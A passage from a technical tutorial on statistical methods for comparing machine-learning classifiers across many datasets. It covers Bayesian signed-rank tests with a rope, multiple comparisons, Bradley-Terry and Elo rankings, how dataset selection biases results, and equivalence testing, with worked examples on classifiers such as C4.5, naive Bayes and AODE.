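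For naive Bayes and AODE, the Wilcoxon p-value is about one in a million. Without a rope, all 150,000 posterior draws in the tutorial favour AODE. With the rope, the probability that AODE is practically better falls to 0.897, because it leads by less than one percentage point on many datasets. The difference is statistically significant, but there is about a 10% posterior probability that it is usually negligible.

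Naive Bayes and J48 show the reverse pattern. Their rank gap of 0.60 is just below the CD and would exceed the threshold of 0.57 at the 10% significance level, yet the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.463. J48 wins on 31 datasets and loses on 20, but that difference accounts for only 0.20 of the gap. The other 0.40 comes from datasets on which AODE or hidden naive Bayes ranks between the two.

### From p-value to posterior probability

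On a single dataset, the posterior probability that the true mean difference has the opposite sign to the observed one is exactly half the two-sided p-value. This is because the Bayesian correlated t-test uses the same Student curve as the corrected t-test, but centres it on the observed mean difference instead of zero. On anneal, p = 0.00065, so the probability that AODE is more accurate than naive Bayes is 0.9997.

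For the signed-rank tests, the relation is approximate. Both the frequentist and Bayesian tests depend on the share of pair averages that are positive. If the classifiers are equally good, this share varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3N), or 0.08 for 54 datasets. The random Dirichlet weights in the Bayesian test produce roughly the same spread around the observed share. Without a rope, the probability that the leading classifier is better is therefore close to 1 − p/2.

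The table checks this for six pairs in the tutorial where the rope has little weight.

| Pair, leader first | Wilcoxon p | 1 − p/2 | Posterior probability for the leader | P(rope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48, naive Bayes | 0.463 | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.004 |
| J48 graft, naive Bayes | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.002 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.015 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 graft | 0.084 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.020 |
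| AODE, J48 | 0.077 | 0.962 | 0.911 | 0.026 |
| AODE, J48 graft | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.035 |

The rule works well for four of the pairs and overstates the probability by about 0.05 for the two that include AODE. Part of this error comes from the rope. The rest may come from an asymmetric distribution of differences, because the variance in the Wilcoxon formula assumes a symmetric one.

When little of the posterior probability lies in the rope, a posterior probability above 0.95 that one classifier is better corresponds to a two-sided p-value below about 0.10. This is why hidden naive Bayes is judged better than J48 in the Bayesian analysis, but not in a test at the usual 5% level, where p = 0.067. With the mean-ranks paper's accuracies, the p-value of 0.12 would correspond to a probability of about 0.94, just below the 0.95 threshold.

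### Many pairs at once

The 0.95 rule also applies to each pair separately, with no correction for testing six pairs. If all four classifiers were equally good and the analysis had no rope, at least one pair would pass the threshold in about 35% of experiments, because the range of four independent normal variables exceeds 1.645 × √2 standard deviations that often. Matching a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require a threshold of 1 − 0.05/12, or 0.996. In the table, only the difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes passes it.

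Benavoli and colleagues reject such corrections because they depend on the analyst's intentions. Someone who compares naive Bayes with four other classifiers would test each pair at 0.05/4, while someone who compares all five with each other would use 0.05/10. These two analysts could draw different conclusions about the same pair from the same data. Benavoli and colleagues instead rely on the rope to limit false alarms.

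The rope gives less protection against false claims when the differences vary more widely. When the differences between two classifiers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the rope is the most probable of the three regions in the signed-rank test only if their standard deviation is below about 3.3r. With a wider spread, nearly every draw favours one classifier or the other, and a false claim occurs in about 10% of comparisons however many datasets there are. For hidden naive Bayes and J48, the standard deviation is about six points and r is one point, so the rope gives almost no protection.

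### The case for partial pooling

The argument that Bayesian analysis needs no correction for multiple testing comes from *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009). It concerns multilevel (hierarchical) models, which here assume that the true averages of all the groups come from a common distribution. This assumption pulls the estimates towards each other, an effect called shrinkage or partial pooling. Such a correction instead leaves the estimates unchanged and widens the intervals around them.

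In a simple normal model, with σ_θ the spread of the true averages and σ_ȳ the standard error of each measured one, pooling changes the z-value for a pair of groups to

z_pooled = z / √(1 + σ_ȳ²/σ_θ²).

If the true averages and the noise have the same standard deviation, a z-value of 2.4 becomes 1.7. If the true averages are much more spread out than the noise, the z-value hardly changes. The model makes a large adjustment only when the groups' true averages are similar, which is when false claims are most likely.

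Gelman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulations of a coaching programme in eight schools, where the true effects varied less than the measurement noise. Uncorrected classical tests found at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Of the significant differences, 63% had the correct sign in the classical analysis and 89% in the multilevel one. Pooling can also allow more claims than a correction does. For average mathematics scores in US states, which differ a lot, the multilevel model supported a larger number of confident comparisons than a classical analysis that limited the share of false discoveries.

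The Bayesian signed-rank test has no such level, because it analyses each pair separately. The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues pools across datasets but not across classifiers, so running it on six pairs doesn't provide this protection either. Benavoli and colleagues suggest a multilevel model of several classifiers for future research. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues had earlier proposed a Bayesian version of the Friedman test in *A Bayesian nonparametric procedure for comparing algorithms* (2015).

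Partial pooling doesn't guarantee a low family-wise error. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, simulated 201,600 datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, some of which had the same true mean. They called two groups different when the 95% interval for their difference excluded zero. When pooling was weak to moderate, even a slight imbalance in the group sizes could push the family-wise error above 5%. A score table has this kind of imbalance when cells are missing.

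Gelman restated the argument in a later post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), with the condition that the prior and the data model are correct. A common normal distribution is doubtful for classifiers when the pool contains near-copies such as J48 and J48 graft. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) includes his remark that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". The same page lists his paper with Eric Loken on why multiple comparisons can be a problem even for researchers who are not fishing for results.

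### Equivalence does not chain

Pairwise verdicts may not combine into a consistent grouping. Suppose A, B and C have accuracies of 0.800, 0.808 and 0.816 on every dataset. With r = 0.01, A is equivalent to B and B to C, but C is better than A by more than the margin.

The four real classifiers show a milder version of the same problem. AODE and hidden naive Bayes count as equivalent, and hidden naive Bayes counts as better than both naive Bayes and J48. But AODE doesn't count as better than either, with probabilities of 0.897 and 0.911. A reader who treated AODE and hidden naive Bayes as interchangeable would give AODE two wins that the analysis doesn't support. A paper should therefore report the result for each pair and avoid sorting classifiers into groups of equals.

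### The Bradley-Terry model

Wainer's Bradley-Terry model covers all the classifiers jointly. It gives each classifier a strength that determines its chances against the others. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair, and the model is fitted to the numbers of wins. The logarithms of the strengths come from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation the model also estimates, and this provides the partial pooling. A tie counts as half a win for each side, rounded up in the totals, and a missing score means that no match took place.

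Wainer ranks the classifiers by the posterior mean of their log strengths. In a complete table without ties, this order matches the order by average rank, because classifiers with more total wins get higher estimated strengths. In his experiments with five algorithms and 20 datasets, the two orders matched in only three of ten samples, presumably because of ties. For each pair, he reports the average probability that one classifier beats the other, the share of posterior draws in which that probability exceeds 0.5, and the share in which it lies in his rope of 0.45 to 0.55.

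He compared the model with other tests on samples of results from 16 algorithms on 132 datasets, and counted the model as finding a difference when at least 95% of its draws favoured one algorithm. For each of the other tests, the table shows how many differences only the model found and how many only that test found.

| Sample | Pairs | Extra, against Nemenyi | Missed, against Nemenyi | Extra, against Wilcoxon | Missed, against Wilcoxon |
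|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 algorithms, 20 datasets | 100 | 40 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 algorithms, 50 datasets | 450 | 187 | 0 | 126 | 6 |
| 5 algorithms, 100 datasets | 50 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Wainer concludes that the model is more powerful, but nobody knows which of the extra differences are real. Part of the gain probably comes from overconfidence. Five algorithms on one dataset produce only five scores, but the model treats the ten comparisons between them as independent matches. If all k algorithms are equally good, the variance of the difference between two log strengths is 8/(Nk) under the model, but the variance of rank differences implies that the true variance is (k + 1)/3 times as large. The model's standard deviation is therefore too small by a factor of 1.4 for five algorithms and 2.4 for 16, and partial pooling offsets only some of this.

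Wainer's results fit this explanation. The model's estimates of the differences were less certain when he compared three algorithms than when he included all 16. A correction for multiple testing would have the opposite effect. He also checked the predictions on ten new datasets per sample. For pairs where the model gave one algorithm a probability above 0.9 of being better, it predicted that the favoured algorithm would come out ahead in about 75 cases, and this happened in 64. Only 39% of the observed win rates fell within the model's 90% intervals, but rates from ten datasets are noisy. If the true win rate is 0.7, the observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.14, so even a well-calibrated model's intervals would contain only about half of them.

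The estimated probability of winning was more stable. It changed by 0.006 on average between the runs with three and 16 algorithms, and half of the changes lay between −0.02 and 0.03. The estimate can still be badly wrong in unusual cases. In the constructed example where A and B each win ten of 20 datasets and C, D and E make B look better, the Bradley-Terry model without pooling gives B a 0.86 probability of beating A.

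The accuracies in the mean-ranks paper allow a rough Bayesian analysis of the four classifiers. The estimates below use a normal approximation and count each tie as half a win. They omit Wainer's prior, which would pull them slightly closer together.

| Pair | Wins / ties / losses | Estimated probability of winning | Probability of being stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AODE, naive Bayes | 39 / 7 / 8 | 0.74 | >0.999 |
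| hidden naive Bayes, naive Bayes | 37 / 1 / 16 | 0.69 | >0.999 |
| J48, naive Bayes | 31 / 3 / 20 | 0.66 | 0.999 |
| AODE, J48 | 29 / 4 / 21 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 25 / 7 / 22 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 27 / 1 / 26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The model separates naive Bayes from the other three classifiers and AODE from J48. Two of these four differences are supported by neither the Nemenyi test nor the signed-rank test. Allowing for the understated variance lowers the probability for AODE over J48 from 0.97 to about 0.93.

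Wainer also offers a rule for readers who prefer to work with the estimated probability of winning. Two algorithms are equivalent if the estimate is below 0.55 and different if it is above 0.70. Hidden naive Bayes and J48 therefore count as equivalent, although the signed-rank test gives hidden naive Bayes a 0.966 probability of being practically better. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the win counts, 27 and 26, while the signed-rank test also uses the size of the wins. The rule also ignores uncertainty. In Wainer's example with 20 datasets, XGBoost has an estimated probability of 0.51 of beating LightGBM, which counts as equivalence, but the 89% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.63.

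## The collection of datasets as a sample

The rank tests and the Bayesian analyses treat the N datasets as independent draws from a population of datasets, and their conclusions are about that population. There is no list of all classification problems to sample from at random. Researchers use published datasets, so in practice the population is datasets like the ones that people publish.

A claim that one classifier is better needs a population of datasets narrower than all possible problems, such as medical tables with a few thousand rows. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. As a sample of all possible problems grew, every classifier's average rank would therefore approach the same value.

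### What public collections contain

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets used in 13 earlier studies of models for tabular data. They started with 1,053 distinct names and kept 51 datasets. Of the rest, 254 were alternative versions of other datasets, including 118 generated from physics equations and 62 from Friedman's artificial functions. At least 16 were images of handwritten digits or letters, which are no longer generally treated as tabular data. Many others were tiny, often from textbooks and tutorials. Of the 119 datasets that passed every other check, 68 failed because a random split into training and test data was wrong for the task, for example because the rows had an order in time.

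Only 9 of the 72 datasets in the OpenML-CC18 suite and 39 of the 300 in TALENT, both well-known collections, met the criteria.

The 51 that remain are much closer to real prediction tasks, but they aren't a random sample of them either. Two of the researchers judged each dataset by hand, and they had to drop promising Kaggle datasets with restrictive licences. They acknowledge that such strict criteria drastically reduce the number of datasets, and they call for a larger and more diverse collection.

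### Related datasets and easy ones

Demšar describes results on different datasets as usually independent, but his own pool of forty UCI datasets includes spect and spectf, two encodings of the same heart scans. Closely related datasets tend to favour the same classifier, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent datasets.

Suppose a researcher uses 20 datasets that are really ten, each included twice under different names. The sign test requires 15 wins out of 20 for a significant result, but because wins come in pairs, a classifier reaches that threshold by winning on eight of the ten distinct datasets. If two classifiers are equally good, one of them will reach it 10.9% of the time, instead of the 4.1% expected with 20 independent datasets.

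Partial overlap has a milder effect. If datasets come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then N datasets carry about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 54 datasets in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, that is 27. The CD for four classifiers would rise from 0.64 to 0.90, and the gap of 0.76 between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes would no longer be significant.

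Very easy datasets add to N without separating the classifiers. All four C4.5 variants score 1.000 on mushroom, and the largest gap in average rank is 94% of the CD with mushroom and 98% without it. In an analysis with a rope, easy datasets count as evidence for equivalence. Five more datasets like mushroom would raise P(rope) for C4.5 and C4.5+m in the sign test from 0.75 to about 0.96, enough to declare the two equivalent under the 0.95 rule.

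Erickson and colleagues' criteria exclude a dataset as trivial if one model consistently gets a perfect score or several models tie exactly for the best score. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate strong models. Someone who wants to know whether tuning is worthwhile on everyday problems should keep the easy datasets, in roughly the proportion in which they occur. The researcher has to decide whether to exclude easy datasets before seeing the scores.

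### Datasets that favour a method

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes the main public collection for time-series classification, shows how much selecting datasets can distort a comparison. Its example is a deliberately useless method that discards the first quarter of each series and computes the ordinary Euclidean distance between the rest. This method is no better than the ordinary distance across all the datasets, but it wins on every one of twenty hand-picked datasets. A sign test on those twenty would give a p-value of about two in a million, because the test doesn't account for the datasets left out.

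Selection can also distort results when nobody intends it. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, use the term for any choice of a few unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberate or random. They ranked 13 forecasting methods on subsets of 13 datasets and looked for the subsets that flattered each method:

| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
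|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Papers that introduce forecasting models typically use three to six datasets. The risk of wrongly identifying a method as the best fell by about 40% with six datasets instead of three, but most of the methods could still rank in the top three.

### Demšar's experiment on replicability

Demšar's comparison of the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test, which drew ten of forty datasets 1,000 times, also simulated a researcher who prefers datasets that suit one method. He first measured the accuracy of seven classifiers on all forty datasets. The chance of drawing a dataset was then proportional to

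1 / (1 + e^(−bd)),

where d is the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers on that dataset and b sets the strength of the bias. At b = 0 every dataset is equally likely. At b = 15, with accuracies between 0 and 1, a dataset on which the favoured classifier leads by 0.10 is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one on which it trails by 0.10. He notes that doing this in a real evaluation would be cheating.

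He also measured replicability. If a test rejects in p experiments out of n and does not reject in the other q, the probability that two experiments agree is

R = [p(p − 1) + q(q − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

R is 1 when the test always gives the same result and about 0.5 when it rejects half the time. The table gives the number of rejections at the 5% level in 1,000 experiments with b = 15, followed by R.

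| Pair | t-test | Wilcoxon | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, C4.5+m | 154 (0.74) | 521 (0.50) | 157 (0.74) |
| C4.5, C4.5+cf | 709 (0.59) | 884 (0.79) | 323 (0.56) |
| C4.5, naive Bayes | 178 (0.71) | 662 (0.55) | 171 (0.72) |
| C4.5, k-nearest neighbours | 151 (0.74) | 618 (0.53) | 110 (0.80) |
| naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours | 2 (1.00) | 102 (0.82) | 1 (1.00) |
| discretized naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours | 981 (0.96) | 999 (1.00) | 850 (0.74) |

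If two researchers each drew ten datasets from the same forty, with the same preference, and compared C4.5 with C4.5+m using the Wilcoxon test, they would reach the same conclusion only half the time.

A high R doesn't make a test good, though. The t-test on naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours has an R of 1.00 because it almost never rejects. Demšar therefore added a second measure, one minus twice the variance of the p-values, which favours the Wilcoxon test. For C4.5 and C4.5+m, this measure is 0.98 for the Wilcoxon test, 0.96 for the t-test and 0.90 for the sign test. The Wilcoxon p-values vary least, but they lie close to 0.05, so small changes in them can change whether the test rejects.

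Both measures are probably somewhat optimistic about new data, because all the experiments use the same forty datasets. Demšar advises using as many appropriate datasets as possible, especially when the difference is marginal.

### How many datasets a gap needs

The CD formula can be turned round to give the number of datasets at which a given gap in average rank becomes significant:

N = q² k(k + 1) / (6 × gap²).

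For the C4.5 variants, with k = 4 and q = 2.569, the number of datasets needed is 22 divided by the square of the gap. The third column of the table gives this number on the assumption that the gap stays as it was on the 14 datasets. In a new experiment the observed gap would fall short of the true one about half the time, so the last column gives the number needed for 80% power.

| Pair | Gap on 14 datasets | Datasets needed for significance at 5% | Datasets needed for 80% power |
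|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, C4.5+m+cf | 1.179 | 16 | 28 |
| C4.5, C4.5+m | 1.143 | 17 | 30 |
| C4.5, C4.5+cf | 0.250 | 352 | about 620 |
| C4.5+m, C4.5+m+cf | 0.036 | about 17,000 | about 30,000 |

Three more datasets might have been enough to separate C4.5 from C4.5+m. Separating C4.5 from C4.5+cf would take more datasets than the UCR archive (128) or TabArena (51) contains. Erickson and colleagues count 450 in the PMLB collection, but many are variants of the same artificial datasets.

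The last row also shows why a significant result on a very large collection may mean little. The CD shrinks in proportion to 1/√N while the true gap stays the same, so any nonzero gap eventually exceeds the CD. The sign test has the same problem. If A beats B on 52% of all datasets, the test will usually call the difference significant once there are about 5,000 of them. Two different programs almost never perform exactly equally well, so the null hypothesis is almost always false, and a test will reject it if N is large enough. A rope avoids this because r doesn't shrink as N grows.

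*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compares ways of choosing small subsets of a benchmark. On 30 recommender-system datasets, the best method beat random choice by about 0.05 of a rank position on average, with a Wilcoxon p-value below 10⁻¹⁹. The test's sample was 200 random selections of 24 datasets from the same 30, so any two selections shared about 19 datasets. Running 2,000 selections would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any datasets.

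### How rankings change with the datasets

They mainly asked how well a small subset of datasets reproduces the ranking from the full benchmark. For time-series classification, they had 35 classifiers on 112 datasets and measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, random choice gives a correlation of about 0.92, and picking datasets that differ as much as possible from each other raises it to 0.95. With the median selection method, five datasets are enough for an average correlation of 0.90, but 11 are needed for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 0.90. For recommender systems, an average of 0.90 takes 15 datasets, and no method brings the lower end of the interval to 0.90 within 20.

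These high correlations depend mostly on classifiers that are far apart. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the best model always ranked first. It averages only 0.63 for random subsets of the time-series datasets. A small subset can therefore separate strong classifiers from weak ones and still often rank the wrong one first. The subsets also come from the same 112 datasets that define the reference ranking, which makes agreement a little easier.

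Oh (2026), in *Position*, took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared every pair. One of his measures, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of datasets whose removal reverses the order of two models' mean scores.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Pairs with Wilcoxon p < 0.05 | Average breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, more than two classes | 8 | 7% | 28% |
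| TabArena, regression | 13 | 38% | 30% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 44% | 21% |
| TSFM-Bench, forecasting (absolute error) | 72 | 58% | 22% |

The share of significant pairs rises with the number of datasets, but the breakdown point does not. Oh reduced a language-model benchmark from 57 subjects to as few as seven and found about as many fragile comparisons at every size. He concludes that adding tasks doesn't settle rankings, because tasks in one benchmark share sources and design and so are rarely independent.

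His premise is plausible, but this result doesn't establish it. His three criteria are a win rate, a breakdown point, and the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. All three describe the population of differences, so they don't necessarily improve as N grows. If A beats B on 55% of independent datasets, adding datasets will make the estimate of that rate more precise, but the comparison will still fail his threshold of 60%.

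### What benchmark papers report now

Benchmark builders have started to choose datasets without looking at any method's results. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) starts from 492 OpenML datasets used in 24 studies, filters them, groups the rest into 50 clusters by their measured properties and keeps the dataset nearest to each centre. It also adds six synthetic datasets, for a total of 56. *TabMF* (2026) applies Gusev and Zaytsev's framework to 144 datasets and selects three. Clustering removes near-duplicates and prevents cherry-picking, but it changes the population the sample represents, because a cluster of 30 similar datasets counts as much as a cluster of two. The conclusion therefore gives each kind of dataset equal weight, however often that kind occurs.

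Other datasets are excluded because of the methods being compared. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used 108 of the 128 UCR datasets. They dropped 15 with missing values or series of unequal length, one with a single training example in some class, and four for which some classifiers had no published results. If those results are missing because the datasets require too much computation, leaving those datasets out favours slow classifiers.

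CD diagrams remain standard in time-series classification, and Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Bayesian approaches were not yet widely used. Benchmarks for tabular data now mostly use Elo ratings, which come from chess. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes the live TabArena leaderboard as of June 2026, which compared 27 models on 51 datasets using five summary measures, with Elo as the main one.

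The expected probability that a model with a lead of D Elo points beats another on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale, which means that Elo also ignores the size of wins and can shift when the pool changes. Erickson and colleagues set a default random forest at 1,000 points and obtain 95% intervals by bootstrapping: they draw datasets at random with replacement, recompute the ratings and repeat this 100 times. Four models from their first leaderboard, all tuned and ensembled, show how much depends on the summary:

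| Model | Elo (95% interval) | Average rank | Harmonic mean rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 (1542 to 1595) | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| TabM | 1552 (1523 to 1573) | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1532 (1506 to 1561) | 9.9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 (1388 to 1439) | 14.9 | 3.1 | 11 |

RealMLP's 17-point Elo lead over TabM, another neural network, corresponds to winning on about 52% of datasets. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model for small tables, wins on far more datasets than any of the others but has the lowest Elo of the four. It can run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, and the leaderboard gives it the default random forest's score on the other 18. On those 33, it leads by a large margin. The ranking on all 51 datasets applies to tables of all sizes up to 250,000 training rows, while the ranking on the 33 applies to tables with at most 10,000.

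The appendix of the same paper has CD diagrams based on the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. In each diagram, the top group of models that do not differ significantly includes at least one neural network and one ensemble of boosted trees.

*Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports Elo on several benchmarks, with intervals that measure different things. Its TabArena intervals come from 200 bootstrap samples of the datasets. Its TALENT ratings are averages over 30 random orders of the datasets, and the intervals reflect only how much the ratings vary with the order. A TALENT interval could therefore be very narrow even if another collection of datasets would reverse the ranking.

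Bootstrap intervals cover the uncertainty about which datasets ended up in the collection, but they too assume that the datasets are independent, so related datasets make them too narrow. The intervals for two models' ratings can also overlap even when one model beats the other in nearly every bootstrap sample, because both ratings move together when the datasets change. To compare two models, a researcher should therefore bootstrap the difference between them, as the forecasting benchmark fev-bench does with its pairwise win rates.

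## When a claim of equivalence is justified

An interval for the difference between two classifiers can support a claim that they perform equally well if the whole interval lies within a margin the researcher set beforehand. Most claims of equal performance rest on weaker evidence, usually a shared bar in a CD diagram or a p-value above 0.05. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) lists reading a non-significant result as "no difference" among the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

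### What a shared bar leaves open

C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf look like the best candidates for equivalence in Demšar's table. Their average ranks are 2.000 and 1.964, and they share a bar in the CD diagram at both the 5% and the 10% level. All the results below for this pair are calculations from that table, with the usual margin of 0.01. Each paired difference is the AUC of C4.5+m+cf minus that of C4.5+m.

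| Region | Datasets and differences | Count |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m better by more than 0.01 | breast cancer −0.022 | 1 |
| Within the rope | wine −0.008, voting −0.006, breast cancer wisconsin −0.004, cmc −0.004, iris, mushroom and primary tumor 0.000, rheum +0.003, ionosphere +0.010 | 9 |
| C4.5+m+cf better by more than 0.01 | liver disorders +0.017, adult +0.030, lymphography +0.037, lung cancer +0.042 | 4 |

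A rank gap below the CD does not imply that two classifiers are equivalent, as Ismail Fawaz (2024) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion*.

The observed gap of 0.036, plus or minus the CD of 1.25, gives a rough range of −1.2 to 1.3 for the true gap, and the largest possible gap is 3. Either variant could therefore be a full rank better than the other. With only five datasets, the CD would be 2.10 and nearly every pair would share a bar, so a researcher who treated shared bars as evidence of equivalence would find more equivalence by running fewer datasets.

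More datasets would narrow the range but would not supply a margin in units of performance. If every AUC difference within a dataset were ten times smaller, the ranks, the CD and the bars would all stay the same. The gap of 0.036 in average rank reflects six wins for C4.5+m+cf, five losses and three ties, but not the size of the wins and losses, which average 0.023 and 0.009 in AUC. Nobody can say which gap in average rank would be too small to matter, because a rank gap doesn't correspond to any particular difference in AUC.

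The Wilcoxon test does use the sizes of the differences, but its p-value of about 0.40 for this pair is not evidence of equivalence either.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses, so the null hypothesis is that the classifiers differ by at least the margin r, and the researcher needs enough evidence to reject it before claiming equivalence. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, trace the method to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original. The standard procedure, which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987, is a pair of one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest.

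For N datasets with mean paired difference d̄ and standard deviation s, the standard error is SE = s/√N, and the two statistics are

T₁ = (d̄ + r)/SE and T₂ = (d̄ − r)/SE.

A large positive T₁ is evidence against a true mean of −r or less, and a large negative T₂ is evidence against a true mean of r or more. The researcher claims equivalence at the 5% level if T₁ > t and T₂ < −t, where t is the value that a Student distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. The overall p-value is the larger of the p-values from the two one-sided tests.

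The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the true mean can't be both below −r and above r, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Knopov and Shvai also prove that the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between −r and r. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on its own side. They recommend reporting the interval with the margin so that readers can see how the decision would change with another margin.

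For C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf, the mean difference is 0.0068, the standard deviation is 0.0184 and the standard error is 0.0049. With 13 degrees of freedom t is 1.771, so the 90% interval is

0.0068 ± 1.771 × 0.0049, or −0.002 to 0.0155.

The upper end of the interval is outside ±0.01, so the pair fails the equivalence test. T₁ is 3.41, which easily rules out an advantage of 0.01 or more for C4.5+m, but T₂ is −0.65 (p = 0.26), which does not rule out an equally large advantage for the other classifier. The pair would pass only with a margin above 0.0155. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.19, so the 14 datasets show neither a difference nor equivalence.

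Even if the two variants had the same mean AUC over all datasets of this kind, the equivalence test would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing with 14 datasets and this much variation. The table gives the approximate number of datasets needed for 80% power if the standard deviation of the differences stays at 0.0184.

| True mean difference | Datasets needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 85 |
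| 0.0068, as observed | 200 |

The number rises steeply because the true difference gets closer to the edge of the margin, and the test has to distinguish the two.

Knopov and Shvai ran into the same problem with training runs instead of datasets. They compared two ways of training a model to recognize unfamiliar images and found AUCs within 0.006 of each other. With two runs per method, the equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. In a simulation with the observed variance, two runs per method passed the test only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, they would have needed about 12 runs per method for 80% power.

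### Running the signed-rank test twice

Corani and colleagues write that researchers cannot detect practically equivalent classifiers by running the signed-rank test twice, once against a difference of 0.01 and once against −0.01, because failing to reject both hypotheses doesn't make either of them true. If the data are compatible with both differences, they are also too imprecise to distinguish between differences within the region of practical equivalence.

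This objection doesn't apply to equivalence tests, which require the researcher to reject both hypotheses. Such a test can be built from the Wilcoxon test, and *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) does this to compare the errors of two neural networks. But its appendix describes ranking the differences by absolute size and only then checking which side of the margin each one is on. The differences should be shifted by the margin before they are ranked, because the test assumes that the differences are symmetric around the value it is testing.

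For the C4.5 pair, the lower test adds 0.01 to every difference. Only the breast cancer difference remains negative, and its rank of 8 is below the critical value of 25 for a one-sided test on 14 datasets, so the test rejects its null hypothesis. The upper test subtracts 0.01 from every difference. Four differences remain positive, and their ranks sum to 39, which is too large to reject (p is about 0.2). This version therefore also fails to show equivalence.

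Benavoli and colleagues present the ability to accept a null hypothesis as an advantage of Bayesian analysis. That is true in comparison with tests of zero difference, but much less so in comparison with equivalence tests. In their Bayesian correlated t-test for a single dataset, the posterior probability that the true mean lies below −r equals the p-value of the lower one-sided test, and the same holds for the upper side. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two p-values,

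P(rope) = 1 − p₁ − p₂.

Requiring P(rope) > 0.95 on a single dataset is therefore slightly stricter than an equivalence test at the 5% level, which requires only that each p-value, not their sum, be below 0.05. The same calculation for the mean difference between the two C4.5 variants, with the 14 datasets as the observations, gives a probability of 0.74 that the difference lies within the rope.

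A pair can also be both significantly different and equivalent, if the whole interval lies on one side of zero but inside the margin. This is probably true of J48 and J48 graft, which differ consistently but only slightly. For plain C4.5 and C4.5+m, the 90% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.025. It excludes zero but includes the 0.01 margin, so tuning m raises the mean AUC, but possibly by too little to matter.

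### What a high P(rope) supports

The Bayesian sign test appears much more favourable to equivalence for C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf. The counts are 1, 9 and 4, so a prior weight of s = 0.5 in the rope gives Dirichlet parameters of 1, 9.5 and 4, and P(rope) is about 0.94.

This probability is so close to the 0.95 threshold that minor choices determine the conclusion. With s = 1, the default for this test in the baycomp library, P(rope) is 0.953, and a researcher following the 0.95 rule would declare the variants equivalent. But the ionosphere difference of 0.010 lies exactly on the edge of the rope, and a program working from the printed AUCs would count it as a win for C4.5+m+cf because of rounding in computer arithmetic. The counts would then be 1, 8 and 5, and P(rope) would fall to about 0.84 with s = 0.5 or 0.87 with s = 1.

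Even if the variants had passed, the estimated share of datasets on which they differ by no more than 0.01 would be 9.5/14.5, or about two thirds. On the remaining third, one variant would be better by a margin that the researcher has defined as large enough to matter.

The two figures are compatible because P(rope) is only the probability that the rope is the most common outcome. The next table assumes that 60% of the observed differences fall in the rope, 10% favour the first classifier and 30% favour the second, with no prior weight.

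| Datasets | P(rope) | Probability that at least 75% of all datasets are in the rope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
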